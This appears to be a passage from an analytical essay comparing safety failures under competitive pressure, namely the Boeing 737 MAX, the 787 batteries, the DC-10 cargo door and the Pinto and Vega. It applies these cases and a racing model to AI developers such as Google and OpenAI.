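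Boeing did sometimes put safety before its schedule. During a MAX test flight in March 2016, a pilot accidentally moved a badly designed fuel switch and shut down an engine. A former employee said some senior officials were reluctant to fix the switch properly, but Boeing did fix it. In May 2017, less than a week before it delivered the first MAX, the company suspended all MAX flights because engine parts from a supplier might be defective. It sent about 30 engines back for inspection.

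A possibly defective engine part was an obvious danger with a clear remedy. Recognizing the danger in MCAS required someone to doubt an assumption that most colleagues accepted, and a busy schedule would have discouraged such doubt much more than it discouraged inspecting an engine.

The evidence of haste is strongest for the early design work and the production line in 2018, and weakest for the spring of 2016, when Boeing made MCAS more powerful. There may have been schedule pressure in those months, but nobody has produced a document showing that a manager refused an engineer's request for time to re-examine MCAS.

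### Boeing's merger and its shareholders

In 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, a struggling rival whose chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, became Boeing's president. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, where it designed and built airliners, to Chicago. Critics trace a change in the company's priorities to these events. Stonecipher told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change Boeing's culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

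The economist William Lazonick argued that the priority Boeing gave to shareholders may have left it spending too little on testing and safety analysis for the MAX. He and a colleague calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, and another $17.4 billion on dividends. Buybacks tend to raise the share price, which rewards shareholders and often executives.

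This explanation accounts for much that catch-up pressure does not. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations into Boeing, involving several aircraft programmes and problems such as misshapen fasteners and tools left inside aircraft. Many of these were unrelated to the A320neo. Current and former employees also told the House committee that cost and schedule had gradually displaced engineering judgement.

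But the buybacks came too late to explain why Boeing chose the MAX. They show that Boeing could afford more testing, so they are not evidence that a lack of money stopped it. Comparing two existing sensors would have cost very little next to $43.1 billion. A culture of cutting costs might still have made engineers reluctant to propose even a cheap change, as it seems to have done with synthetic airspeed.

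Boeing's designs had such faults before the merger too. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that a jammed valve had probably reversed the rudder on a 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people. Boeing had designed that rudder system in the 1960s, three decades before the merger. After the merger, Boeing built the tanker version of MCAS with two sensors and a limit of one activation. The company's culture may have made a bad design more likely, but its engineers still produced a good one for a different customer.

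### A regulator too weak to intervene

Perhaps manufacturers will always make mistakes like Boeing's, and the real failure was that nobody outside the company caught this one. The staffing figures and the scattered review of MCAS support this view. So do the disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, in which senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

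The FAA's penalties were also small. In December 2015 Boeing settled the 13 investigations by paying $12 million, roughly what it earned on a single MAX, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement.

A stronger regulator might well have caught the danger in MCAS, as the international panel thought, but the FAA's review after the Lion Air crash gives some reason for doubt. The agency's Boeing office began that review, the FAA's first detailed analysis of MCAS, in January 2019. In its draft of 8 February, the office noted some assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted, including one about how quickly pilots would react, but it found no violation of the regulations and nothing that required corrective action.

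The FAA had not finished the report when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed a month later. By then the office fully understood how MCAS worked and knew that 189 people had died. More staff would not have solved the problem, because the reviewers were asking whether Boeing had complied with the rules, and those rules allowed Boeing's assumption about pilots.

A weak regulator and catch-up pressure can also both help explain the failure. Pressure can lead a company to make more bad decisions, and a weak regulator catches fewer of them before they reach passengers. Boeing would have needed someone to check MCAS even if it had no rival, and better checking might have prevented the deaths even while Boeing was racing Airbus.

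### Pilots and mechanics

The journalist William Langewiesche, a former professional pilot, argued in The New York Times Magazine in September 2019 that both crashes were failures of airmanship. An unwanted MCAS activation looked like a runaway stabilizer, a fault that every 737 pilot should know how to stop. In his view, the crews made a manageable problem fatal by failing to use the trim switches properly or reduce their speed. Langewiesche accepted that MCAS was badly designed, but thought the deeper problem was that airlines had expanded faster than they could train capable pilots.

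Real evidence supports Langewiesche's argument. European authorities banned Lion Air from their airspace from 2007 to 2016. The evening before the airline's MAX crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and landed safely. In its comments on the Ethiopian report, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that the crew could have recovered by using the electric trim and engine thrust properly. It wanted the stated cause to include the crew's failings and the airline's failure to prepare its pilots.

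The House committee answered mainly by listing the pilots' experience. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and his first officer more than 4,200. The Ethiopian captain had over 5,500, but his first officer had only 207. This is a weak reply because long experience does not prove that a pilot can handle a rare emergency.

The Lion Air crew who survived had help from a third pilot, who was travelling as a passenger in the cockpit. He recognised the problem and told them to use the cut-out switches. He was not flying the aircraft or reading checklists, so he could watch what the trim was doing.

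Poor maintenance occurred in the United States as well as Indonesia. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company, had rebuilt the faulty sensor. The FAA revoked the company's repair certificate in October 2019 after finding that it had not followed its own procedures or kept proper records.

The larger difficulty with blaming the pilots is how reliable they would have had to be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a class of failure that regulators tolerate up to once in 100,000 flight hours. Crashes caused by such a failure should happen no more than once in a billion hours. If *q* is the share of crews who fail to recover, then:

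*q* × 1/100,000 ≤ 1/1,000,000,000

So *q* can be no more than 1 in 10,000. Even if Boeing had kept activations within the stricter "hazardous" limit of once in 10 million hours, no more than one crew in 100 could fail. In service, three crews faced a false MCAS activation from a bad sensor, and two of them crashed. Three flights are too few to estimate the true rate, but better training would hardly have brought it down to 1 in 10,000. Langewiesche may have been right that excellent pilots would have survived, but Boeing was selling the aircraft to airlines worldwide and needed nearly all of their pilots to survive.

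### Ordinary error and hindsight

MCAS can also be seen as an ordinary engineering mistake that seems shocking only in hindsight. Boeing's engineers were handling 201 significant changes, and each step towards the final MCAS had a technical reason. They assumed, as official guidance allowed, that pilots would react within four seconds. When someone asked about a faulty sensor, colleagues gave answers they considered reasonable.

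Investigators who already know which system failed can pick out the few messages that warned of the failure. The FAA alone had 234,425 emails mentioning MCAS or angle-of-attack sensors from March 2014 to the day of the Lion Air crash. An employee reading them at the time would have had little reason to stop at the important ones. Employees presumably also wrote many worried emails about other systems that never hurt anyone.

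This account is persuasive about the June 2016 meetings, and it fits the lack of any document showing that a manager accepted the danger to save money. It is much less persuasive about what Boeing told other people. Employees agreed in 2013 to play down MCAS because they feared extra certification work and training. They could know they were making a new system less noticeable to regulators without foreseeing a crash.

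Nor does hindsight excuse the decision to keep the MAX flying after December 2018, when the FAA's own analysis warned of more crashes.

### The 787's batteries

Boeing's 787 Dreamliner is a rough test of all these explanations, because Boeing developed it while ahead of Airbus. Boeing launched the 787 in 2004 and delivered the first in September 2011. Airbus first proposed competing with a modified version of an older jet, redesigned it after airlines complained, and did not deliver the resulting A350 until December 2014.

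The 787 used lithium-ion batteries, which are lighter than the older nickel-cadmium type but more likely to catch fire. Boeing and the FAA knew about this risk. In 2006 one of these batteries exploded during testing at a supplier of the 787's charging system and burned down the building. The FAA had no regulations for such batteries on airliners, so in 2007 it set nine special conditions on matters such as containing or venting hazardous materials.

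In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston, and another gave off smoke during a flight in Japan. Nobody died. Regulators grounded all 787s for three and a half months, until Boeing enclosed the batteries in metal boxes that could contain a fire. The NTSB said in February 2013 that Boeing had expected a battery to give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had two such events in fewer than 100,000 hours, at least 200 times the expected rate.

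The NTSB's final report found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and that the FAA had missed the omission. With both the battery and MCAS, Boeing relied on an optimistic assumption about a new system to judge how bad a failure would be, and the FAA accepted the result.

Comparison with the 787 weakens the case for some of the remedies proposed for the MAX. The 787 had a new type certificate, so the changed-product rule did not cause its battery problems. Those problems occurred even though the FAA had singled out the batteries for special attention, which makes it less certain that a formal paper on MCAS would have exposed its dangers. Delegation and Boeing's safety culture look more important because both programmes shared them.

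Boeing was under pressure with the 787. The aircraft was three years late, Boeing had promised airlines a great deal, and Airbus had overtaken Boeing in total deliveries the year before the launch. But Boeing had no rival aircraft to catch. If anything, Airbus was the one catching up, with the A350. After the 787 battery fires, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for the A350, partly to avoid a delay, so schedule pressure contributed to the safer choice.

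Boeing could therefore have misjudged a new system, and the FAA could have missed the mistake, without catch-up pressure. That pressure better explains why the MAX needed MCAS and why Boeing had promised so early that pilots would not need simulator training. Those commitments made it expensive to treat MCAS as new and dangerous. The 787's engineers had no comparable reason to play down the risk of its batteries, but they still underestimated it.

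## Other manufacturers under pressure from a rival

The Pinto and the 737 MAX became case studies because people died in them. Both were developed in a hurry, which may help explain the disasters but is weak evidence about hurried programmes in general. Social scientists call this mistake "selecting on the dependent variable", which means picking cases by their outcome and then looking for a shared cause.

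Studying only failures can mislead. Suppose that over several decades manufacturers rushed out 50 products to answer a rival and developed 200 others at their own pace, and that one in ten of each group went badly wrong. That makes five failures among the rushed products and 20 among the others. Someone who studied only two of the five would find that both were responses to a rival and might well blame the haste, although haste made no difference in this example. To see that, the researcher would also need to study the 45 rushed products that turned out well and the 200 that weren't rushed.

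There is also more evidence about manufacturers whose products were involved in accidents. Congressional staff read Boeing's internal emails because two aircraft had crashed. Nobody has published a similar collection from the A320neo programme, whose engineers may have complained about their schedule just as much. Almost every manufacturer has a rival, so an investigator who looks for competitive pressure after an accident will usually find some.

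Comparisons with other manufacturers can't fix this completely. The DC-10, for example, is also well known because it crashed. But a few can test narrower claims, such as whether a firm that has fallen behind has to hurry, or whether only the firm that is behind takes risks.

### Airbus's slow answer to the 787

When Boeing launched the 787 in 2004, Airbus did roughly what Boeing later did with the MAX. It offered an improved version of its early-1990s A330 with new engines and called it the A350. Airbus expected this to cost around €4 billion and be ready in 2010.

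Some airlines ordered it, but others thought it was a poor match for an all-new aircraft. In March 2006 Steven Udvar-Házy, who ran one of the world's largest aircraft-leasing companies, publicly urged Airbus to start again. That July Airbus announced the A350 XWB, a completely new design with a wider cabin. Estimates of its development cost run to more than €10 billion. Airbus first promised deliveries for 2012, soon changed that to 2013, and handed over the first aircraft in December 2014.

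Boeing's response to the A320neo went the other way.

| | Airbus, after the 787 | Boeing, after the A320neo |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preference | Re-engined A330 | New aircraft |
| What important customers wanted | A new aircraft | A quick answer |
| Final choice | New aircraft, 2006 | Re-engined 737, 2011 |
| Expected wait after the rival's first delivery | Four to five years | A little over one year |

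Boeing had expected to be about four years behind the A320neo if it could deliver a new aircraft by 2020. In 2006, Airbus accepted a gap at least that long, so falling four years behind does not force a manufacturer to take the quick option.

Airbus had no cash to spare when it chose the slower answer to the 787. In 2006 its giant A380 was late and over budget, and its parent company was in turmoil. European governments helped by lending money that Airbus would repay out of sales, but the existing A330 probably mattered more. Airbus's sales chief, John Leahy, argued that the A330's low purchase price let it compete with the 787 on medium-length routes, even with its old engines. Airlines kept ordering it, especially as the 787 slipped. The 787's delays also reduced the A350's lag behind it to 39 months.

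Airbus and Boeing also faced different rival products. The 787 was an all-new aircraft, so Airbus could not match it by putting new engines on an old airframe. Boeing could nearly match the A320neo that way, because the A320neo was itself an old airframe with new engines. Airbus's managers may have been no more patient than Boeing's, since they began with the quicker approach and dropped it after customers persuaded them to.

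Airbus eventually put new engines on the A330, launching the A330neo in July 2014, five months before the first A350 delivery, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Rolls-Royce was late with the engines, and the first delivery moved from a planned March 2018 to November. By then a delay did much less damage, because Airbus also had the new A350 to sell. Airlines had ordered 559 A330neos by October 2026, well short of the 1,000 that Airbus hoped to sell.

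The A350's early safety record is very good. In its first ten years of service, to the end of 2024, nobody aboard an A350 died in an accident. In January 2024 one hit a coastguard aircraft on the runway while landing in Tokyo and burned out. All 379 people on the airliner escaped, but five of the six on the smaller aircraft died. Qatar Airways grounded some of its A350s because their paint was breaking up and exposing the layer that protects against lightning, though the European regulator did not consider this a safety problem.

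The A350's clean record over ten years is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 787 also flew for its first ten years without a death on board, despite its battery fires. A single well-made aircraft can't show that slower programmes are generally safer. The A350 is much better evidence of what a company can choose to do when it is behind a rival.

### The cargo door on the DC-10

McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed were developing three-engined, wide-bodied airliners of about the same size at almost the same pace, mostly for the same customers. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 first flew on 29 August 1970, and Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar followed eleven weeks later. The DC-10 entered service in August 1971 and the TriStar in April 1972. Boeing was also selling the larger 747, and the industry called the contest the "Jumbo Wars". According to the FAA, many people doubted that the market could support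 three wide-bodied aircraft.

The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, which saved space in the hold but meant that the cabin's air pressure pushed it open, not shut. A member of the ground crew closed it in three steps:

1. An electric motor turned four latches around rollers on the door sill. If they turned far enough, pressure on the door could no longer force them back.
2. The worker pulled down a handle on the outside, which slid a locking pin behind each latch.
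3. The same handle closed a small vent in the door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit.

If the latches were not fully closed, the pins were supposed to block the handle. The vent would then stay open, the aircraft could not build up dangerous pressure, and the light would stay on. But the pins, the vent and the light all depended on the same linkage. A person who pushed hard enough could bend that linkage, and all three safeguards would then falsely indicate a locked door.

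This happened in Detroit on 12 June 1972. The motor stopped before the latches had closed, and a baggage handler forced the handle down with his knee. He noticed that the vent was crooked and showed it to a mechanic, who let the aircraft leave. At 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the door blew off and the rear hold lost its air at once. The cabin above was still pressurised because there were no vents between it and the hold at that point, so the cabin floor collapsed into the hold. The cables to the tail ran through the floor beams, and the pilots lost the rudder, the rear engine and most of their control over pitch. They landed safely in Detroit. Eleven of the 67 people aboard had minor injuries.

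The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) describes a test in which 120 pounds of force stowed the handle with the pins out of place. Moving the warning switch less than an eighth of an inch could turn off the cockpit light. On 6 July 1972, less than a month after the accident, the NTSB recommended a lock that could not be closed with the pins out of place, and a way to relieve the pressure on the floor.

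McDonnell Douglas already had reasons to worry about the door. In July 1970, a month before the first flight, a cargo door had blown off during a pressure test on the ground and the floor had collapsed. Three airlines had also reported that the latch motors were failing because their supply wires were too thin. Two weeks before the Windsor accident, the company had recommended thicker wires, but it had presented them as a way to avoid delays and had not said that the fault might be dangerous.

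### A private agreement and a warning

After Windsor, the FAA's western office began to prepare an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must obey, on the DC-10's door. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), an engineer's account of the case, reports that the head of the FAA then spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and the two agreed that service bulletins, which are the manufacturer's advice, would be enough. The FAA never issued the directive.

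One bulletin added a one-inch window so that ground crew could check a locking pin. The door was about 15 feet above the ground, and at night they needed a torch to see the pin. Another bulletin added a metal plate to stop anyone forcing the handle. McDonnell Douglas did not mark this one as urgent, and nobody modified the floor.

That was a safety shortcut of the kind Ford took in 1971. The company knew about a danger and chose the least disruptive remedies on its list. The FAA points out that a known fault could have hurt sales when each manufacturer needed a trouble-free aircraft. That motive is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial, and a company with no rival might also have wanted to avoid an embarrassing order from its regulator.

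Fifteen days after Windsor, Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, wrote a memo to his boss. Convair built the DC-10's fuselage for McDonnell Douglas. Applegate described the planned changes as "Bandaid fixes" and recalled the failed ground test of 1970. He argued that even a perfect door would not be enough, because a bomb or a collision could also depressurize the hold and collapse the floor. He expected DC-10s to crash in the next twenty years unless the design changed.

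Convair's managers did not pass this on. According to Design News, they thought McDonnell Douglas must already know about the problems. They were probably right, since a door had blown off in McDonnell Douglas's own test. But Applegate had also said that McDonnell Douglas was setting Convair up to take the blame, and two companies worried about liability were unlikely to discuss the matter frankly.

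### Paris, March 1974

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London, unusually full because of a strike at British Airways. The baggage handler who closed the rear door noticed nothing wrong, because nobody had taught him to check the pin through the small window and he could not read the instructions beside it. At about 11,000 feet the door came off. The weak part of the floor had been under an empty lounge on the aircraft over Windsor, but on this one it was carrying rows of passengers, and it collapsed completely and cut the controls to the tail. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people aboard.

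McDonnell Douglas built the aircraft after issuing the bulletins, and its records showed that it had made all the recommended changes, but the plate that stopped people from forcing the handle was missing. France's BEA concluded in *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines* that the changes were insufficient as well as incomplete.

The missing plate complicates the case against the private agreement. The FAA has argued that a directive might not have saved this aircraft, because the paperwork already showed the work as done. That is a fair point about the door, but it is less convincing about the floor, which the NTSB had also wanted changed. A vented floor might have kept the controls working even after the door came off.

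The FAA issued a directive on the door four days after the crash. In 1975 it ordered changes to strengthen or vent the floors of the DC-10, the TriStar, the 747 and the Airbus A300. The change that Applegate wanted was therefore feasible, and the FAA had the power to require it, but did so only after 346 people had died.

### Two firms in the same race

McDonnell Douglas flew and delivered its aircraft before Lockheed did, yet it still left a known danger in the aircraft. A narrow lead can apparently put as much pressure on a firm as being behind, because the leader has customers to lose.

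Lockheed was in the same race but did not produce the same door. Aviation writers usually describe the TriStar's cargo doors as plug or semi-plug doors, which fit into the frame so that cabin pressure helps hold them shut. Such doors depend much less on whether a motor has turned a latch far enough. No TriStar crashed because it lost a cargo door. However, the 1975 order also covered the TriStar's floor.

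AirlineReporter (2015), an enthusiasts' site, blames the difference on McDonnell Douglas's insistence on a strict budget, "even at the expense of safety". This is one writer's judgement, but it points to a factor that differed between the two firms, unlike the race, which both were in.

McDonnell Douglas built 386 DC-10s for airlines, while Lockheed sold only 250 TriStars and gave up making airliners. Lockheed's greater care with the door probably had little to do with this outcome. The TriStar was late largely because Rolls-Royce, which made its engines, went bankrupt in 1971.

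### The Chevrolet Vega

The closest comparison for the Pinto is the Vega, which General Motors (GM) put on sale a day earlier to compete with the same imports. In October 1968, GM's chairman, James Roche, announced that the company would have a small car on sale in about two years, and the Vega went on sale 23 months later. Ford's board approved the Pinto 20 months before its launch. The two intervals start from different events, a public announcement and a board's approval, and both firms had done some design work earlier, but there is no sign that GM took much longer than Ford.

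GM gave the Vega an aluminium engine without the iron cylinder liners such engines normally had. Many Vega engines overheated, wore out early or burned oil, and the bodies rusted badly. John DeLorean, who took over Chevrolet in 1969, later said the front of an early prototype had broken off after eight miles on the test track. He blamed GM's central engineering staff, who had designed the car with little help from the division that would build and sell it.

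In 1972 GM recalled the Vega three times for safety reasons. The largest recall covered about half a million cars, most of those built by then, because a rear wheel could come off with part of its axle. The other two were for throttles that could stick open and exhaust damage that could start a fire.

So two firms hurried to answer the same rivals and both sold cars with serious faults, as the usual story about haste predicts. But the faults were quite different, so while haste may make some defect more likely, it doesn't explain why Ford's was in the fuel tank.

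Even the more general claim is uncertain, because carmakers also recalled vehicles they had not rushed. In December 1971 GM announced that it would recall 6.7 million Chevrolets, many of them large, conventional cars, because their engine mounts could break and jam the throttle. GM chose the aluminium engine to leap ahead of the imports, even though an ordinary iron engine would have been quicker to develop, and it took on more new technology than it could test in two years. Boeing, by contrast, kept as much of the old aircraft as it could in the MAX, so catch-up pressure can evidently push a firm towards too much new technology or too little.

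### A mathematical model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models when competitors will give up safety for speed. The model describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but the paper suggests that it also applies to other races in which coming first is a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

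A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks losing is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because its AI would work only with that probability. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will not bother to undercut the leader as long as:

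*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. At any level above Δ/*e*, the follower would overtake it. With *e* at 0.5, the size of the gap has a large effect, because the safety level is twice the gap until it reaches 1.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Follower's capability | 0.8 | 0.5 |
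| Gap, Δ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Leader's safety, Δ/*e* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of disaster, 1 − *s* | 80% | 20% |

In the small-gap race, the follower would have to cut its safety below 0.1 to win, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.1. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the follower has no reason to try. If the gap were 0.5 or more, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

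In the model, the risk also depends on what teams know about capability. With two teams, *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, the average chance of disaster is about 42 per cent if everyone knows everyone's capability, 56 per cent if each team knows only its own, and zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to give up safety, since it might have won anyway. With other values the order of the first two can change, but complete ignorance is never the most dangerous case.

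### How well the model fits

The dates when the real competitors' products reached customers roughly measure the gaps between them, but time is only a stand-in for Δ, which is a difference in ability.

| Race | Gap | Which firm had the serious safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vega and Pinto | 1 day | Both, with different faults |
| DC-10 and TriStar | 9 months | The leader |
| A320neo and 737 MAX | 16 months | The follower |
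| 787 and A350 | 39 months | The leader, with its batteries |

The DC-10 fits the model best. McDonnell Douglas was slightly ahead of an equally capable rival and would accept little delay for safety, as the model predicts for a leader with a small Δ. The A350 partly fits too, because Airbus was too far behind to win by cutting corners.

The model predicts that the leader in a close race will be the dangerous one, but in the MAX's case Airbus led and Boeing's aircraft crashed. The prediction fails because the model has only one winner, so the follower's product never exists and its safety doesn't matter. In the airliner business both aircraft go on sale, and second place can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That also explains why Airbus spent more than €10 billion on an aircraft it knew would arrive years after the 787, even though a team that far behind in the model would lose.

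Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but Boeing paid heavily for the MAX crashes while Airbus went on selling A320neos. A manufacturer that expects to pay for its own accidents has a much stronger reason to be careful than a team in the model, provided it recognises the danger. Ford and McDonnell Douglas both knew about the dangers in their products and still put off the remedies, so the expected cost was evidently not always enough to make a manufacturer act.

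The model also assumes that teams choose *s* deliberately. This reasonably describes Ford's decision to wait for the law and the agreement to avoid a directive on the DC-10. It fits MCAS and the 787's batteries poorly, because Boeing's engineers seem to have misjudged those risks rather than knowingly accepted them. The model doesn't account for such mistakes, which may cause more accidents than deliberate trade-offs do.

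### Why aviation is not a race to the bottom

Airliner manufacturers have competed fiercely for decades, and although this competition did not cause flying to become far safer, it did not prevent it either. Bauranov (2026) reports in *Crash Course for Robotaxis* that aviation had 10 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in the 1930s, 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s, and that the rate has fallen a great deal since.

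In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt examined whether competition is pushing aviation companies to adopt AI before it is safe. Such pressure can cause a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its standards because the others have, or governments weaken their rules to attract business. Hunt interviewed people in the industry and looked at how companies were using AI. According to the summary in Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021), he found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety. Companies were using AI for tasks such as predicting maintenance needs and planning routes, and were not giving it control of the aircraft. Military aviation was even more cautious.

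Airlines have thin profit margins and would like to save money through automation, so the caution needs explaining. The summary mentions several conditions:

- Regulators demand very high standards, and certification is slow and expensive, so a firm gains little by rushing out an unproven system.
- A crash is extremely costly to the manufacturer. Hunt's example is the 737 MAX, which brought fines, lost orders and lasting damage to Boeing's reputation.
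- Firms avoid competing on safety, because an accident to one puts passengers off flying with any of them. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it.
- Companies are unusually open about their mistakes, and they invest in testing without being told to.

The last of these has institutional support. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to report near-misses in confidence to a system that NASA runs, as Bauranov describes. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) explains that people might keep quiet if they could be identified, and that analysts use the reports to find warning signs before an accident. Rivals who learn of each other's near-misses this way can avoid repeating them, whereas the dangerous information in the race model is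 about rivals' capabilities, which may lead them to cut corners to stay ahead.

Hunt's conclusion is probably right about AI in the cockpit, but it is harder to extend to everything that aircraft manufacturers do, because strict rules held back competition only where regulators applied them. The MAX came out of the same industry, with the same regulators and the same fear of accidents. People generally regard an AI pilot as new and dangerous, so a company that wanted one would face years of scrutiny. MCAS, which Boeing presented as part of an older system, did not face that scrutiny. Similarly, the FAA had the power to order changes to the DC-10 but let the manufacturer handle them privately.

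Hunt may also have found no race for a simpler reason. In 2020 regulators had no established way of certifying an AI system to fly an airliner, so no manufacturer could have won a race by being quicker. His study is good evidence that the lack of a route to certification keeps firms from rushing, but it can't show how they would behave if regulators created one and one firm got its system certified first.

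## What the cases suggest for AI developers overtaken by a rival

Boeing's and Ford's worst decisions were not always their most hurried ones, so the 737 MAX and the Pinto support only part of a common argument about AI companies. The companies that build the most capable AI models overtake one another every few months, and people who worry about this often cite the 737 MAX, while some also cite the Pinto. They usually argue that Boeing and Ford fell behind, hurried and sold something deadly, and that an AI company in the same position will probably do the same.

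### How writers on AI risk use the cases

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cites the MAX in arguing that market incentives and regulation will not be enough to make AI companies build safe systems. It says that Boeing made "unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors", and that the crashes were a direct result of shortcuts and of pressure on inspectors. Boeing did re-engine the 737 to keep pace with Airbus, and the new engines created the need for MCAS. But "direct result" is too strong, because no published document shows a manager accepting a weaker MCAS to save time, and the engineers who rated its failure as less than catastrophic may simply have been wrong.

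The same paper cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in development. This finding fits both cases better than the paper's more famous point, because Ford's stylists settled the Pinto's short rear end before the engineers could test it, and Boeing had settled the 737's height in the 1960s.

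By 2023 the argument also included the Pinto, described as a car that Ford developed in only 25 months and sold with its fuel tank in a dangerous place. The schedule was short, though probably not as unusual as that figure suggests. The bigger problem with the argument is that haste can't explain why Ford kept putting off cheap remedies in 1971, after the car was on sale. If anything, this makes the Pinto a more worrying precedent, because it suggests that a company may keep postponing safeguards even without a launch deadline.

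*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) discusses the MAX alongside the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger*. NASA's engineers saw damage to the shuttle's rubber seals on flight after flight, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues describe four causes of this pattern: pressure to keep to a schedule, false confidence from past success, information that never reaches the people who need it, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they oversee.

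The MAX fits three of these well, but it is a poor example of false confidence. MCAS had been in service for only 17 months before the Lion Air crash, and Boeing had no series of harmless misfires to get used to. False confidence better describes the four months between the two crashes, and also Ford's recall office, where staff saw reports of burned Pintos and treated them as normal for small cars. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode them. That is true of some engineers and some features, but in the 2016 emails about MCAS, people seem instead to be reassuring one another with wrong answers.

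The paper examines the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and it acknowledges that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. It also suggests a way to tell whether AI companies are drifting or learning. Changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety if they are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting.

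*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adapts the title of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for AI systems). It uses Chernobyl and a lost American submarine as examples of haste, and classifies the MAX as a failure of incentives. That seems right for the simulator promise and the manuals. But the paper's claim that business pressure made Boeing suppress many safety activities around MCAS goes further than the evidence. The paper also says Boeing offered regulators the system's record on the air force tanker as sufficient evidence. If Boeing did, the argument was bad, because the tanker's version had safeguards that the MAX's lacked.

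The two papers draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same crashes. Hendrycks and colleagues want more technical research on making models safe. Kroll and colleagues reply that safe components do not by themselves make a system safe, and they reject the question of risk "from AI" as distinct from the organisations that use it. MCAS supports both positions. It responded to the sensor reading as its designers intended, and the crashes resulted from the combination of a sensor, a stabilizer, several alarms and two busy pilots. But a technical change, comparing the two sensors, would have prevented both crashes.

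All these writers have the benefit of hindsight. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) warns that it may be fairly difficult to identify when and where Boeing went wrong. That caution applies even more to AI companies, because no congressional committee has published their internal emails.

### Google in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, other companies respond with their own releases, "often cutting short planned safety evaluations". The Boeing 737 MAX and Ford Pinto cases only partly support this claim.

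OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the general public. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and speed up its ethics reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

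Google's plan to shorten its reviews is therefore fairly well documented, but what happened to the review of Bard is disputed. The New York Times reported in April that two reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and that their director, Jen Gennai, had removed their recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected mistakes and listed additional risks. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it went ahead. Both accounts are concerning, because either a manager weakened a warning to protect a launch or Google had set up a review that could not stop one.

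OpenAI was the incumbent when Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Within two weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The work that Altman is known to have postponed was commercial, including advertising and shopping tools. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had turned down some employees who wanted more time to improve the model, while OpenAI said the model had been in development for months. These reports do not establish that OpenAI skipped a safety test, because asking for time to improve a product is different from asking for time to test its safety.

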